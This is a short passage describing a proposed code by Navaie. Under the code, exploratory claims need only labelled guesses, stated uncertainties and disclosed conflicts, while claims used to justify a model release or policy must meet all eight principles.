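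Under Navaie's code, people exploring an early idea would only have to label their guesses, note the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. They would need to follow all eight principles only for claims that someone will use to justify releasing a model or making policy, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.
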